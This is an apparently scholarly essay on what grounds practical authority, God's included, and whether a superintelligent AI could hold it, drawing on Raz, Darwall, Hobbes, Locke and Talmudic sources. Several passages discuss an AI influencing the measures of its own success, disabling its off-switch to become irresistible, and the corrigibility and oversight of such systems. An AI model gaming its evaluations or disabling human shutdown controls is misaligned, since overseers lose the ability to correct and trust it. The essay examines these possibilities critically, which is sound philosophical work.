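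Estlund also describes a case in which someone acquires authority without being appointed. After a plane crash, a flight attendant organising help for the injured tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. Estlund thinks it would be wrong of Joe to refuse her authority, and that he is therefore under it even if he refuses. One could similarly argue that the household would be wrong to reject the adviser's authority while the river is rising, partly because of what the adviser knows. But this argument depends on a duty to accept direction when other people are in danger, so it would give the adviser no authority over what a household plants in its garden, even if the adviser knew far more about vegetables.

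### Standing to make a demand

Stephen Darwall objects that Raz bases authority on the wrong kind of reason. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines someone standing on your foot. You might get him to move by pointing out that he is causing pain, which is bad and which he could stop. A passer-by could point out the same thing. You might instead demand that he get off. This appeals to your authority over who stands on your foot, and if he ignores the demand, he wrongs you in particular.

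Darwall argues that practical authority always involves standing of this second kind, and that expertise doesn't provide it. Suppose a financial planner knows so much that her client would do best to treat her every instruction as final. If he spends his savings on a boat instead, he has been foolish. But unless he has agreed to follow her instructions, she has no more standing to hold him to account than Hadsell's personal trainer would have.

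One reply is that many of the reasons an authority serves are duties we already owe to other people. Suppose that one household owns the only tractor in town and has a duty to help its neighbours escape. The adviser tells it to clear the north road. If the household does nothing, it wrongs the neighbours on that road, who would have the same complaint if the household had learned from a gauge that the road was blocked. It is hard to see how the adviser acquires a complaint of its own.

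Even if a directive should replace our own judgement, that isn't enough to give its author a right to command either. Raz thinks an authority's directive should replace our weighing of the reasons, but so should a reading from an infallible gauge, since adjusting the reading to fit our own guess would defeat its purpose. He compares following an authority with taking advice and "being guided by any of the technical devices". The comparison helps explain how it can be rational to obey, but not why we would owe obedience, because we don't owe obedience to devices.

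Placani reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She argues that when an authority meets Raz's conditions, a person has good reason to act as if it were legitimate, which isn't the same as a reason to believe that it is. A follower of Raz could reply that legitimacy is nothing more than meeting those conditions. That reply would satisfy someone who already accepts the service conception, but Darwall's objection is that legitimate authority involves something more.

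Raz accepts part of the criticism. Placani notes that he says his conditions aren't always enough to make an authority legitimate, and that other moral considerations may matter. He also discusses the objection that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, which consent or membership of a community might supply. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* presses this objection for elected governments, arguing that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes them legitimate. But according to Kirby, Raz gives consent only a small role, since he thinks it can justify a regime that narrowly misses his conditions but usually not one that falls well short.

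### The genius and the apostle

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard thought that confusing authority with brilliance was also a religious mistake. In *The Difference Between a Genius and an Apostle* (1849), he says that a genius is what he is through his own gifts, whereas an apostle is someone God has sent. He thinks St Paul can't compare with Plato or Shakespeare as a writer, but that an apostle's words bind his hearers because of who sent him, while a genius's words should be judged by their content.

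Kierkegaard uses examples to distinguish authority from superior intellect. A person who will obey the king only after finding out whether he is a genius has already refused to treat him as king. A son who honours his father because the father is exceptionally clever isn't honouring him as a father. If Christ and a theology graduate both say that there is eternal life, Kierkegaard thinks their statements are equally profound and differ in that Christ has authority.

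If Kierkegaard is right, believers who obey God because he is the best judge of what to do treat him as an infinitely gifted genius. A superintelligence would also be only a genius, however far its abilities exceeded ours. Its makers might send it to speak for them, as a government sends an ambassador, but then it would have only the authority they could give it.

Kierkegaard insists that an apostle can't prove that God sent him, since any proof would turn obedience into agreement with the evidence. But then his hearers can't tell an apostle from a fraud or a man who is sincerely mistaken, so this account fails Raz's requirement that people be able to recognise an authority. Most religious traditions also test people who claim to be prophets, partly by what they say, and someone who announced that God wanted a massacre would fail. A defender can accept such tests as a way of exposing impostors,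 but still hold that passing them isn't what makes someone an apostle.

Kierkegaard is more convincing about what authority isn't than about where it comes from. He says an apostle gets his authority from God, but that doesn't explain why God has any. Kierkegaard answers that God differs from human beings in kind, and no amount of human excellence narrows the difference. But a difference in kind doesn't by itself confer a right to command, so someone who doubts that God has this right will want to know which part of the difference confers it.

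### Rulers whose reasons nobody can follow

Estlund, Darwall and Kierkegaard would object to any claim to rule based on judgement alone, even a modest one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a very large gap in judgement causes problems of its own, because the main requirements in theories of government depend on the assumption that rulers and ruled have similar minds.

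Rost deliberately gives the AI a limited job. It far exceeds any human institution in ability, but it has authority over one specified area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. It at least tries to carry out its mandate. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its powers at regular intervals. He then applies six criteria, and finds that four of them fail for reasons that no particular design of AI would remove:

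| Criterion | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it explain itself and impose consequences? | Much weaker, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but might be solvable |
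| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where smaller bodies can't? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost explains this partly by how checks on power work together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and replace him. With a superintelligence, Rost argues, these checks all fail at once, because they all depend on overseers who can judge its performance.

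He considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, since people could follow directives they didn't understand if the AI had a good record. But a very capable AI changes the world in which it is judged. If the flood adviser has the river moved, the town never finds out how many floods its own engineers would have prevented. The AI might also foresee how people will measure its success and influence the measurements. So even a superb record may not show that Raz's conditions are met.

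It is less clear how much the six criteria prove. Rost takes them largely from democratic and republican theory, which already values reasons that citizens can follow, so an AI defined as beyond human understanding was likely to do badly. He raises this objection himself and replies that the criteria give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the accountability criterion, for instance, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. But he tests each institution on only one criterion. He also says that failing any single criterion makes a proposal inadequate, while admitting that real institutions don't meet all six perfectly. By that standard the European Commission might be inadequate too, since he finds that some domination remains there.

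Two of the failures also depend on how Rost sets up the case. He makes the AI a single system, which guarantees a single point of failure, and he accepts that several AIs checking one another might do better. The legitimacy failure arises only if nobody can follow the AI's reasons even with full access to them. Rost expects this because he thinks the AI's advantage would come from thinking in ways that humans can't. But an answer can be hard to find and easy to check. It might take a superintelligence to find the two large prime factors of an enormous number, but an ordinary computer can check them by multiplying. Some government decisions may be like this, such as where to build a flood wall so that it protects the most houses. Others, such as how much to spend on the old rather than the young, probably aren't. Rost concedes that if the AI's reasoning is merely hidden, and better tools could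 reveal it, the problem of legitimacy becomes a technical one.

God fails several of the criteria more clearly than any AI would, since nobody can shut God down or vote on renewing his mandate. A theist will say that a ruler who can't make mistakes doesn't need correcting. This is a reasonable reply for accountability and corrigibility, which exist mostly to catch errors and abuses. It doesn't help with legitimacy as Rost understands it, because citizens can't assess a ruler's reasons if they can't follow them, even if the reasons are perfect.

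Rost says the assumption of similar minds has gone unexamined because it has always held. That may be true of the modern theories he surveys, but Aristotle stated the assumption when he argued that citizens should take turns at ruling because none of them stands out as a god would. Aristotle thought that if the assumption failed, people should obey whoever did stand out, whereas Rost thinks we would need a theory of legitimacy that nobody has yet written.

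## Creation, ownership and power as grounds for authority

Aristotle's godlike man would judge better than his fellow citizens, but he didn't make them, and together they could probably overpower him. God, as most theists think of him, made everyone, and nobody can resist him. Kierkegaard thought God's authority came from a difference in kind between God and human beings, and creation and power are the two most obvious differences that might matter.

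### God's workmanship

In *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), John Locke argues that people are God's property because God made them. He writes that they are the workmanship of one all-powerful and infinitely wise maker, who sent them into the world on his business and made them to last as long as he pleases, not as long as other people please.

Locke argues that murder is wrong even where there is no government, because a person's life belongs to God. Nobody may destroy it, including the person living it, just as a tenant may live in a house but may not burn it down. He adds that people are born equal, and that none of them has authority over another unless God clearly appoints one to rule the rest.

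So far the argument is about how people must treat what belongs to God. It would show that they must also obey him only if property owed its owner obedience, which Hadsell denies. If a woman builds a piano, nobody may take it from her or stop her from selling it, but the piano has no duties. Following the philosopher Daniel Layman, Hadsell argues that if God owns us, nobody may take us from him or stop him from doing as he likes with us. Deriving a duty to obey God from his ownership of us requires a further principle.

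She could say that the piano has no duties only because, unlike us, it can't understand orders. But people held as property by slave-owners could understand orders too, and hardly anyone now thinks they had a moral duty to obey. She might reply that slave-owners had no real title because they hadn't made the people they claimed to own. Her argument would then rest on the act of making, and the philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Hadsell quotes, asks why that should matter. If you found out that Satan had made you, you wouldn't conclude that you had to obey him.

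A theist can answer that creation gives authority only to a good creator. That may be right, but goodness alone doesn't seem to produce a duty to obey, and if Huemer is right, neither does creation alone. The theist still has to explain why the two together would.

#### Everyone as God's slave

Some Christians have embraced the comparison with slavery. *How Many Slaves Does God Have?* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Religion*, traces the claim that every human being is a slave of God. Lactantius, a Christian writer of the early fourth century, was one of the first to make it. The article finds no clear basis for the claim in scripture and argues that it was shaped by Christian polemics against religions with other gods and by the Roman view of the emperor as both a master of slaves and the head of a household.

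An odd origin doesn't make an idea false. But a Roman who assumed that slaves must obey their masters could conclude that he must obey God just by thinking of God as his master. Anyone who rejects that assumption about human masters needs another argument for obeying God.

The American abolitionist David Walker also argued from God's ownership of human beings that slavery is inherently wrong. If every person already belongs to God, no person can belong to another. As in Locke, the claim that God owns us works better as a limit on human masters than as an explanation of God's authority. It would also limit a superintelligence, because a machine that took control of human beings would be taking what belongs to God. On Locke's view, God could appoint the machine as our ruler, but only if he made this clear to everyone.

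### Gratitude

The argument from gratitude also starts from what God has done for us. Children owe their parents gratitude for what their parents have given them. The philosopher C. Stephen Evans suggests that, because God is the source of every good thing we have, we may owe him a debt of gratitude so large that only obedience could satisfy it.

Murphy aimed his baseball card example at this argument. In it, a man whose friend saved his life still owns his cards until he hands them over. A larger debt doesn't help the argument much. If the friend had saved his life five times, he would be more ungrateful to keep the cards, but she still wouldn't own them.

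Hadsell mentions that the argument could be improved by drawing on the philosopher Romy Eskens's view that some duties of gratitude are enforceable, so a benefactor may demand thanks. If so, God might have standing to demand worship. But a grandmother who has standing to insist on a thank-you letter doesn't have standing to choose her grandson's career. Gratitude would give God a right to rule only if we owed him whatever he asked for, and nothing in the ordinary idea of gratitude suggests that we do.

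### God as a parent

Most arguments from creation start from a right that the maker acquires. Hadsell's own theory starts from a duty. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Anyone who causes a child to exist takes on duties to that child. Hadsell finds this idea in Kant, who argued that parents bring a person into the world without his consent, so they must try to make him content with his condition. In the same way, a driver who injures a pedestrian has to help her recover, though having a child isn't a way of injuring it.
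2. God causes every human being to exist, so he is everyone's parent in this sense.
3. Parents have a duty to form a close relationship with their child. A father who walks out without a good reason treats the child as worth less than she is.
4. God is holy and we aren't, and nobody unholy can have that kind of relationship with him. So God has to make us holy.
5. He can't do this simply by willing it, since changing our characters without involving us would violate our dignity or leave our characters badly formed. He has to educate us, by giving us commands and holding us to account for obeying them.
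6. Nobody can have a duty that is impossible to fulfil. God can fulfil his duty only if his commands bind us, so they do bind us.

If this argument works, God has authority over everyone, whether or not they consent, but only for the purpose of making them holy. An order to torture a child would not be binding, because obeying it could never make anyone fit for a relationship with a perfect God. Many defenders of divine command theory say only that God would never give such an order. The argument also suggests an answer to Huemer. If Satan had made us, he would have a parent's duties to us but no right to order us to serve his own ends.

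For theologians who deny that God can have duties to us, Hadsell offers another version, in which God has a duty to himself to act in character. It would be cruel, and therefore out of character, for a loving being to create someone with deep needs and then abandon him, so God owes it to himself to look after us.

Hadsell admits that what God's duties require is partly a mystery. A human parent who could stop her child from dying of cancer would have a duty to do it, but Hadsell thinks God may not have this duty. This is a serious difficulty for the theory, because if God's duties as a parent are so unlike ours, it's hard to be confident that he has the duty on which his authority depends.

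The step from duty to authority is also doubtful. The driver who injured the pedestrian must pay for her treatment and perhaps visit her in hospital, but he can't order her to do her exercises. If she refuses, she will recover badly, but he will have done his duty. God might likewise do all that a good teacher can do without giving binding commands. Swan points out that teachers, pastors and friends help form people's characters by advising, warning and rebuking them, and that this doesn't give them the standing to impose duties.

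#### Do we grow out of it?

The driver can't give the pedestrian orders because the pedestrian is an adult. Swan's main objection is that most of us are adults too. Parents have authority over young children because young children can't yet weigh reasons and decide sensibly for themselves. The authority shrinks as they learn to, and then disappears. Locke thought the same about human parents.

Hadsell replies that this isn't obvious. By having a child, parents expose someone to lifelong risks, so their duties may also last for life, even if they carry them out differently as the child grows up. He argues that God's task lasts for life too, unless Wesleyans, who follow the eighteenth-century preacher John Wesley, are right that people can become perfectly holy before they die. Hadsell also says that God keeps his authority over someone who wants nothing to do with him, just as a parent keeps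 hers over a child who will always behave badly. He thinks even such a person longs, deep down, for union with God.

Swan answers that Hadsell confuses a lasting responsibility with a lasting right to give orders. A mother may worry for years about her adult daughter's money and boyfriends, and may plead with her to reconsider, but she can no longer give her a duty to eat her vegetables or be home by nine. If the daughter still obeys, the arrangement lasts only as long as she agrees to it. The rebel is also an adult, and making mistakes doesn't put an adult under anyone's authority.

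Hadsell also notes that some precocious children are as mature as many 18-year-olds, yet we don't usually say that their parents lose authority when the children reject them. Swan thinks this shows only that law and custom sometimes recognise maturity late. He seems right, since a rule that everyone comes of age at 18 will be late for some people and early for others.

Hadsell could say instead that adults are children compared with God, but maturity depends on reaching a certain level of judgement, not on how one person compares with another. A 40-year-old doesn't become a child again when she meets someone much wiser. Swan likewise says that normal adults have mature judgement even though their capacities are incomparably lower than God's. For the same reason, a superintelligence's far greater intelligence would not entitle it to treat us as children.

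Even without Swan's objection, the theory has a consequence that many believers would dislike. Hadsell says God's authority lasts as long as his task is incomplete. If God finishes making people holy in heaven, the saints there would no longer owe him obedience. Perhaps keeping them holy is also part of the task, but Hadsell would need to explain why people who are already holy still need orders.

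Swan concludes that God has authority over adults only if they accept it through a covenant. Hadsell finds it strange that God could have no authority at all over many people.

### Who made whom

Creation can't give a superintelligence authority over the people who built it, or over anyone else alive at the time, because the AI didn't create them. If creating someone confers authority over them, the developers have authority over the AI.

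A Lockean would presumably say that an AI without a mind belongs to whoever made it, as a plough does. The Lockean answer is less clear for an AI with a mind like ours. According to Hadsell, Locke saw human parents as only the occasion for God's creating a child, so the child is God's workmanship and not theirs. A Lockean could say the same of engineers, in which case a company that owned a thinking machine would be taking God's property, as a slave-owner does.

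Hadsell's theory fits developers better. They create the AI without asking it and try to give it a good character. If the AI could be wronged, they would be something like its parents, and the theory would give them duties to it as well as authority over it. But on this theory, God has to give commands because he can't simply change our characters himself. Developers routinely change an AI's character through training, so they need its obedience less. If the AI had the kind of dignity Hadsell thinks we have, changing its character this way might be wrong, and developers would be closer to God's position.

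It would also be hard to say who an AI's parents are. The causal account of parenthood already faces the objection that it seems to count doctors who carry out IVF as parents. The causes of an AI include engineers, investors and the millions of people who wrote the text it was trained on. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that someone who causes another person to be in need must make sure that she is looked after, but doesn't have to do it himself. Hadsell sets this aside because only God can meet our need for God. A company has no such special role, so it might fulfil its duty by handing its AI over to a public body, and any parental authority would presumably pass to that body.

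If Swan is right, the developers would lose any authority they had as the AI's parents once it reached the judgement of a competent adult, as it presumably would on its way to superintelligence. That might be just when they most wanted the authority. They could still be justified in switching the AI off if it became dangerous, because we may stop an adult from hurting other people without having any authority over him.

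A superintelligence could have a parent's authority over minds it made. If it built a simple mind and brought it up, it would have duties to that mind and, for a while, the right to tell it what to do. But if it copied itself, the copy would have adult judgement from the start, so parental authority would not apply. A superintelligence might also create human beings, for example by growing embryos in artificial wombs. It would then be something like a parent to those people until they grew up, but it would have no parental claim on anyone else.

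### Irresistible power

Thomas Hobbes had rejected the arguments from creation and gratitude about forty years before Locke's book appeared. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he says that God's right to rule and punish comes from his "irresistible power", not from having made us or from any gratitude we owe him.

Hobbes thinks that without government everyone would have a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. By a right he means a freedom to act, which puts nobody else under a duty. Because people are roughly equal in strength, nobody can enforce a claim to rule, and trying to do so leads to war. It is therefore rational for them to give up the right and agree on a sovereign. In his earlier book *De Cive*, Hobbes imagines a man so strong that everyone else together couldn't resist him. This man would have no reason to give up his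 right, so he would keep it. On this account, God keeps his right to rule for the same reason, and his power doesn't create a new one.

Hobbes applies this to the book of Job, in which God allows terrible things to happen to a good man. Job's friends assume that he must have sinned, and Job insists that he hasn't. God answers by asking Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes takes this to mean that God agrees that Job is innocent and justifies the suffering by power alone. Hobbes adds that God could have made people sick and mortal even if nobody had ever sinned, just as he did with animals, which can't sin.

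However, Hobbes doesn't count everything in God's power as God's subject. To reign, in the proper sense, is to rule by words, by giving orders, promising rewards and threatening punishment. Stones and animals aren't God's subjects, because they can't understand orders. Atheists aren't either, because they don't recognise any order as God's, and Hobbes counts them as God's enemies.

Hobbes says that God's subjects have to obey him because they are too weak to do anything else. A weaker person who has given up hope of resisting a stronger one has to yield to him, and we can know by reason that we are in this position with God. In a note for readers who find this hard to accept, Hobbes asks them to imagine two omnipotent beings. Neither would be obliged to obey the other, so he concludes that we have to obey God because we aren't omnipotent.

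The note shows how little Hobbes means by obligation here. The student who hands over his lunch money also gives in to someone stronger, and he may run away if he can. The only difference in God's case is that escape is impossible. That gives us an excellent reason to obey God, but it doesn't explain why someone who could escape would be wrong to do so.

### A ruler with nobody above him

Al-Ashʿarī, a tenth-century Muslim theologian, also held that God could afflict people without wronging them, but for a different reason. His opponents, the Muʿtazilites, charged that God would be unjust to unbelievers if he willed their unbelief. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 6.1.2, “Al-Ash’ari”* summarises his reply that God is gracious to some people and not to others, and is just either way. On his view, God is the supreme monarch, with nobody above him who can command or forbid him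 anything, so nothing he chose to do would be wrong.

Al-Ashʿarī's argument rests on God's rank rather than his strength. A boxer who could knock out every policeman in town would still be subject to the law, but God is not, because he is its author, as Legenhausen explains in *Notes Towards an Ash'arite Theodicy*. On this view, God can create evil without being evil, just as he can create motion without moving.

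Even if al-Ashʿarī is right that God can't wrong anyone, that doesn't explain why we must obey God. A foreign diplomat may be immune from prosecution without having a judge's authority. Al-Ashʿarī does think we must obey, because he holds that God's commands create our duties. But that is a separate claim, and God's having no superior isn't enough to support it.

Legenhausen thinks al-Ashʿarī's conclusion can be defended without the claim that God makes morality. Some theories base morality on facts about human beings. John Rawls, for example, thought people have certain duties to one another as equals because they would choose principles imposing those duties if they bargained from an equal position. God isn't our equal, so on such a theory he may have no duty to prevent every evil he could. Legenhausen still thinks God must keep his agreements.

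A superintelligence might not be our equal either. If ordinary duties hold only between equals, it would then have none to us, but we would also have none to it, including any natural duty to obey it. Al-Ashʿarī himself would not exempt an AI. In his view God created everything, and a machine would be under God's law just as we are, however powerful it became.

### Being forced and being obliged

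In the 1670s the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf criticised Hobbes for confusing obligation with force. Both can put pressure on us, but Pufendorf thought that obligation also works on our conscience, so that we admit we would deserve punishment for ignoring it. A man who hands his purse to a robber may be terrified, but he doesn't think he would deserve to be shot if he kept it.

Pufendorf held that a ruler needs both the strength to limit our freedom and good reasons for doing so. He thought such reasons could include having done us great good, or wishing us well and being better able than we are to look after us. Our agreement to be ruled could be another.

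A benevolent superintelligence could have every ground for authority on Pufendorf's list except perhaps our agreement, so the list offers little protection against rule by an AI. But the list seems to grant authority too easily. A doctor may have saved a man's life, wish him well and know far better than he does what he should eat, and she still can't oblige him to change his diet. Even without the list, the distinction between force and obligation is enough to show that irresistible power doesn't create a duty to obey.

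Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made a related charge in an essay on justice written in the early 1700s. He thought Hobbes had confused what someone can do with what he ought to do, and compared him with Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic* who says that justice is whatever suits the stronger. Leibniz argued that if power made people just, they would be just in proportion to their power, and experience shows that they aren't. He added that an evil being powerful enough to rule the world would still be evil, even if everyone had to honour it out of fear.

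Hobbes can answer the point about proportion. He claims only that a being nobody can resist has no reason to give up the freedom that everyone starts with, not that the strong are more just than the weak. Someone who is merely stronger than his neighbours still needs to make peace with them, because they could join forces against him. But the rest of Leibniz's charge is hard to answer. Even if an irresistible being has no reason to stop ruling us, it doesn't follow that we do anything wrong by trying to stop it.

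Leibniz also thought that Pufendorf was arguing in a circle. Pufendorf held that our duties come from the will of a superior, but also that nobody counts as a superior without just reasons for ruling. If so, some standard of justice must exist before the superior commands anything. Divine command theorists face the same problem in explaining the duty to obey God.

### A machine that nobody could resist

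Hobbes's argument covers any being that nobody can resist, whether or not it made us, so it would also apply to a sufficiently powerful AI. Levandowski's reasoning when he advises people to get on good terms with a future AI is close to what Hobbes calls natural obligation, in which the weak yield because they have no hope of resisting.

Applied to an AI, the argument has strange results. The AI would have no natural right to rule while its developers could switch it off, but it might gain one by disabling the switch, without becoming any wiser or kinder. It would lose the right if the developers repaired the switch or a second company built a rival of equal strength, because it would no longer be irresistible.

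If power alone conferred authority, benevolence would also make no difference. An AI that tormented innocent people would have as much right to rule as one that cured their diseases. Hobbes accepts in his discussion of Job that God's right to rule does not depend on goodness. Believers who agree with him can at least add that God is good, but they could not assume that an AI was good just because nobody could stop it.

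The argument relies only on God's power, so anyone who rejects it about God must also reject it about a superintelligence. Someone who accepts it about God could reply that no real machine would be irresistible, since it would need electricity, chips and people to repair it. That may be true for a long time, but this reply gets weaker as machines become more powerful.

Hobbes also mentions a real advantage of such a ruler. If subjects couldn't hide their bad intentions from a man and nobody could resist him, they wouldn't need to swear oaths, because he could punish anyone who broke a promise. An AI that watched everyone could do the same, and people could then safely trust strangers. It would keep the peace very well, but this doesn't show that people would owe it anything.

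Locke takes almost the opposite view of overwhelming power. He writes that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power without consent puts himself in a state of war with that person, who may fight back, because someone who takes away my freedom may well take everything else too. People who knew that an AI was benevolent wouldn't have that fear. But Locke also thinks that using force without right creates a state of war whatever the intention, and that people belong to a political society only if they have consented to join it.

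## The view that authority requires acceptance by the governed

Locke held that nobody joins a political society without consenting, but he thought God's authority over us needs no consent because God owns us. Murphy and Swan think that even God has practical authority only over people who have accepted it, though they disagree about what counts as accepting it.

### Murphy on submitting to God

Murphy starts from the fact that many sound principles are too vague to act on. One of his examples is that people ought not to drink to excess. A man who agrees still has to decide how much is too much, and he might let his wife set the limit. If she says two glasses, her saying so is part of his reason to stop at two. Murphy calls this "consent in the acceptance sense". A person who consents in this way treats someone else's orders as settling what a principle requires of him.

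Murphy doesn't think accepting God's authority is a kind of promise. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, breaking a promise is wrong because it lets down someone we have invited to rely on us. An omniscient God would know in advance whether we were going to keep our word, so we couldn't let him down that way. Murphy relies instead on the idea that a rational person's decision stands until she finds a consideration she overlooked when she made it.

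Submitting to God means accepting his orders in this way about everything. Dodsworth sets out Murphy's reasons for doing so. God weighs reasons perfectly and cares about our good. We owe him gratitude, and he can't have our obedience unless we give it. He is also better placed than any state to coordinate what people do. Murphy thinks we would still make decisions, because God knows how valuable it is for us to make them and would issue only a limited set of commands.

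Dodsworth doubts that this is a decisive reason to submit completely. A car owner does well to listen to her mechanic, but she can listen without putting herself under his orders, and she may decide that a repair can wait. Someone who already understands why she should go to church every week learns nothing about that by submitting. Murphy himself accepts that few of God's commands solve coordination problems the way a rule about which side of the road to drive on does.

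#### Does acceptance do any work?

If Murphy's reasons for submitting to God are decisive, refusing to submit is never reasonable. He says that people can free themselves from God's authority only by "engaging in the deepest unreasonableness". A critic can object that acceptance seems to make no difference to how people ought to act, because Murphy already holds that everyone has decisive reason to do what God commands.

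But consent often matters even when withholding it would be unreasonable. A woman with a burst appendix has decisive reason to agree to an operation, but if she understands her situation and refuses, the surgeon may not operate.

Acceptance also changes what God can require. Without authority, he would have no grounds for ordering people to rest on the seventh day when any day would do. Once they have accepted his authority, he can choose a day, and his choice gives them a duty to rest on it.

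The acceptance view also changes what wrongdoers are guilty of. Murphy, discussing the prohibition of homosexual acts, says that people who break it without having submitted to God are guilty of failing to submit, not of disobeying him. Dodsworth adds that someone who refuses to submit in order to escape the duties that would follow may also be guilty of evasion.

#### The weather forecaster

Dodsworth has a more damaging objection. He imagines that he has decided to wear whatever a television weather forecaster recommends. One hot, muggy day she recommends a wool hat and a winter parka for her own amusement, and he ignores her. He has been inconsistent, but she has no more right to complain than anyone else who notices, and he can drop the arrangement whenever he likes. Murphy's theory seems to imply that she had authority over his clothes, which is absurd.

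Following Darwall, Dodsworth concludes that authority requires one party to address their submission to another, who must accept it and so gains the standing to hold the first accountable. The forecaster might not know that someone had submitted, but God would. Dodsworth wonders, though, whether knowing from theology that God has heard you is enough if God has never told you so.

Dodsworth also thinks that love gives a better reason to submit than any of Murphy's. A husband who knows when to stop drinking may let his wife set the limit because it reassures her. Dodsworth argues that for a Christian who already loves God, refusing to submit would mean not trusting God and would violate the relationship. This seems right, but it gives people who don't love God no reason to submit, and Murphy wanted to show that everyone has one.

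### The covenant at Sinai

In Swan's theory, people come under God's authority through a covenant that both sides make in public and can renew, break and repair. His main evidence is the story of Israel at Mount Sinai. In Exodus 19, God offers to make the Israelites his treasured people if they keep his covenant. Moses puts the offer to the elders, the people answer together that they will do everything God has said, and Moses takes their answer back to him. In chapter 24, the people agree again when Moses tells them all the laws, and a third time after he writes the laws down and reads them aloud.

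Swan infers that they could have said "no thanks". They knew the terms before they gave their last two answers, and God had heard them agree. Dodsworth's forecaster had no such agreement to appeal to when he went out in short sleeves.

People born after Sinai had not agreed to the covenant, and Swan doesn't think they inherited it simply by descent. He points to later ceremonies at which Israel accepted it again: in Moab before entering the promised land, at Shechem under Joshua, at the coronation of King Saul and in the time of Nehemiah. Parents also had to teach the covenant to their children, and every seventh year the whole people, including children and resident foreigners, were to gather and hear it read.

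On this theory, most people aren't under God's comprehensive authority, because they never made a covenant with him. Hadsell found that strange, but Swan thinks it is what the Bible describes. Deuteronomy 14:21 forbids Israelites to eat an animal that has died naturally, but allows them to give the meat to a foreigner living among them. Both would be eating the same meat, but only the Israelites had agreed to the rule.

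#### Passages that don't fit so well

In Genesis 9, God tells Noah and his sons that he will demand an account from anyone who takes a human life, and he doesn't wait for them to agree. Swan replies that everyone already has reason to treat a basic rule against killing as obligatory. But Swan would still have to explain why God may punish people over whom he has no authority. Locke's view that anyone may punish a murderer where there is no government could help him.

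Deuteronomy 29 is harder for Swan to explain, although he cites it as one of the renewals. Moses says there that God is making the covenant also with those who are "not here with us this day", which Jewish tradition usually takes to include the unborn. If so, the later ceremonies may only have reminded people of duties they already had. Joshua 24 supports Swan better. Joshua tells the people to choose whom they will serve, names other gods they could choose instead, and calls them witnesses against themselves when they choose the Lord.

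It is also unclear how free Israel was to refuse. Since the 1950s, scholars have compared the Sinai covenant with treaties between Hittite kings and weaker rulers. These treaties often began by listing what the great king had done for the weaker one, and in Exodus 19 God likewise begins by recalling what he did to Egypt. The weaker ruler agreed to the treaty knowing the size of the great king's army, so he may not have been free to refuse.

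### The mountain overhead

The rabbis of the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, saw this problem. Exodus says the people stood at the foot of the mountain, in a phrase that can also mean underneath it. In the tractate Shabbat (88a), Rav Avdimi takes the phrase literally. He says God held the mountain over Israel like an upturned tub and told them that if they accepted the Torah, all would be well, and if they didn't, this would be their grave.

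Rav Aha bar Yaakov replies that this gives Israel a strong protest against the Torah. His term for "protest" comes from commercial law. A person being forced to sell his property could declare before witnesses, ahead of the sale, that he was acting under duress, and later use that declaration to undo the sale.

Rava, another rabbi, answers that the Jews accepted the Torah again in the days of Ahasuerus, the Persian king in the book of Esther. He quotes a verse in which the Jews "confirmed and accepted", and takes it to mean that they confirmed what they had accepted long before. In context, the verse is about celebrating the festival of Purim.

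Rava looks for a later acceptance that nobody forced, instead of saying that God's threat was harmless or that God needed nobody's agreement. His answer supports Swan more strongly than Exodus does. But it gives Israel an excuse for breaking the covenant in the centuries between Moses and Esther, when the prophets condemned Israel for doing so. The thirteenth-century commentator Nachmanides raised this difficulty and answered that God had given Israel its land on condition that it kept the Torah.

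Hobbes would have rejected the protest. He thought that where there is no government, promises made out of fear are binding, so a man who promises a ransom to save his life has to pay it. He reasoned that the man gets his life in return for the promise. But that gives the captor credit for not carrying out his own threat, and most legal systems now refuse to enforce such bargains.

A threat is different from a warning. Suppose the adviser in the town by the river says that everyone will drown unless they agree to follow its orders, because only an orderly evacuation can save them. This is a warning, since the danger comes from the river, and the townspeople's agreement might well bind them even though they had no sensible alternative. If the adviser opened the dam itself, it is making a threat, like the mountain held over Israel at Sinai. An in-between case is an adviser that could easily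 stop the flood but won't until the town accepts its rule. That looks much more like a threat, since anyone who can save a town so easily has a duty to do it without asking for anything in return.

Warnings are harder to distinguish from threats when they come from God, because he created the dangers he warns about. In the same passage of the Talmud, Resh Lakish says that God created the world on the condition that Israel would accept the Torah, and would otherwise have returned it to chaos. A creator who can prevent everything is responsible in some way for every danger he warns people about. A machine can honestly say that it didn't create a danger, at least until it begins to control the systems that cause or prevent it.

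### Outvoting a heavenly voice

In another tractate, Bava Metzia (59b), Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other rabbis about whether a certain kind of oven can become ritually impure. To prove his case he makes a carob tree uproot itself and a stream run backwards, and finally a voice from heaven says he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers with a line from Deuteronomy, that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. Years later someone asks the prophet Elijah how God reacted, and Elijah says that God smiled and said "My children have triumphed over me".

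The journalist Sigal Samuel applies the story to AI in her Vox essay *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (2025). She takes it to mean that only humans can decide matters of law, even if a divine voice disagrees. She argues that even an AI with perfectly good values shouldn't make our decisions for us. She told the story to Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, who sided with his namesake in the story. "I'm not willing to let go of that sovereignty", he said.

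The rabbis' own explanation is narrower. Rabbi Yirmeya says that God already gave the Torah at Sinai and wrote in it that the majority decides, so the sages rely on God's earlier words when they overrule God's voice. Similarly, a legislator might call a court to tell the judges what she meant by a statute. She knows better than anyone what she meant, but under the constitution the judges decide the case. Nobody in the story doubts that the voice is God's, and God doesn't claim afterwards that the sages had no right to ignore it.

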